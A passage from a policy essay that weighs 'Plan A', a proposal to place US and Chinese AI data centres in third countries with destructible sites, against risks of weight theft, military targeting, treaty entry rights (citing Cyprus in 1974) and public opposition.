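NIPP (2026), an American institute that takes a hawkish view of China, argues that China accepts the benefits of trade agreements and uses its power to stop others from enforcing its obligations. It expects AI rules to constrain the United States more than China. Plan A assumes bad faith on both sides, so it calls for sites that can be destroyed instead of promises. But this addresses only the promises that the United States and China make to each other. If China can prevent the United States from enforcing a trade deal, it can probably put much more pressure on Mongolia, which sells most of its exports to China.

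#### Would the host steal the weights?

Anyone with long-term physical access to a data centre might copy the weights or spy on its users. Plan A partly avoids the problem by publishing the research done in training data centres, which leaves fewer secrets to steal, though the weights would still be worth stealing.

Astral Codex Ten describes another safeguard, a network connection so slow that sending out a model's weights would take decades. At about 3 kilobytes a second, or roughly 500 words of text a second, a 2-terabyte model would take twenty years to send. This would work for a site that does only research, but a gigawatt site serving the public would need to send far more data. Publishing the logs also suits research-only sites. A host worried about spying scandals would do better to accept research sites and leave those that handle private conversations in their owners' countries.

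None of this stops someone from walking out with stolen data on a storage device. Guards could search people for such devices, but the guards would work for the host.

#### Would the host become a target?

Hosts of American bases can hope that nobody will attack them, but under Plan A the site is chosen because it could be attacked. Brookings expects adversaries to become more interested in data centres as a way to harm their rivals. If both powers kept the treaty for ten years, the host would collect rent without being attacked, but a dispute between them over Taiwan might bring foreign troops to the site even though the host had no part in it.

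Kokotajlo replies that enforcement would be relatively bloodless. A remote site with few staff, a warning period and chips that the owner can disable would all help limit casualties. The legal side is more worrying, because if the treaty let a rival enter the host's territory to enforce it, the host would be consenting in advance to a foreign military operation whose timing and size somebody else would choose. Cyprus accepted a clause of this kind in 1960, when the Treaty of Guarantee gave Britain, Greece and Turkey a right to take action if the island's constitutional order broke down. Turkey cited the treaty when it invaded in 1974, and Turkish troops are still there.

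A host should therefore refuse the rival any right of entry and instead offer to cut the power itself. The rival would then have to trust the host, which lowers p. Giving the rival a kill switch would partly offset that drop without letting its soldiers cross the border.

#### Would the public accept it?

Luisa Rodriguez, who interviewed Kokotajlo for 80,000 Hours, said that if she were Canadian she might protest quite a lot. Others would probably object too, judging by German opposition to Chinese investors and American opposition to data centres near people's homes. Nobody seems to have polled Canadians or Mongolians on hosting a rival's data centre with a plan in place to destroy it, but they seem unlikely to support it however the question is worded.

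Kokotajlo says that if Canada refuses, the two powers can pick another country, and that several would probably love the money and influence. He is probably right that some country would volunteer. GZERO Media describes smaller countries looking to data centres for their next source of growth, and a government can sign before its public has noticed. But the governments most willing to ignore public hostility are often the ones that, in Cooley's theory, break their contracts most easily. Picking a more willing host may therefore make the arrangement politically easier but also raise q.

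Forethought would reverse the plan by banning new data centres first and letting AI improve slowly through better software. This would avoid much of the problem, because there would be little new compute to place anywhere. Kokotajlo calls this a reasonable alternative, but he points out that nobody can uninvent an algorithm, and that extra chips may help make AI safer. Banning new data centres first would also give governments time to test a host with something small, such as a shared verification site, before asking any country to host a gigawatt of compute.
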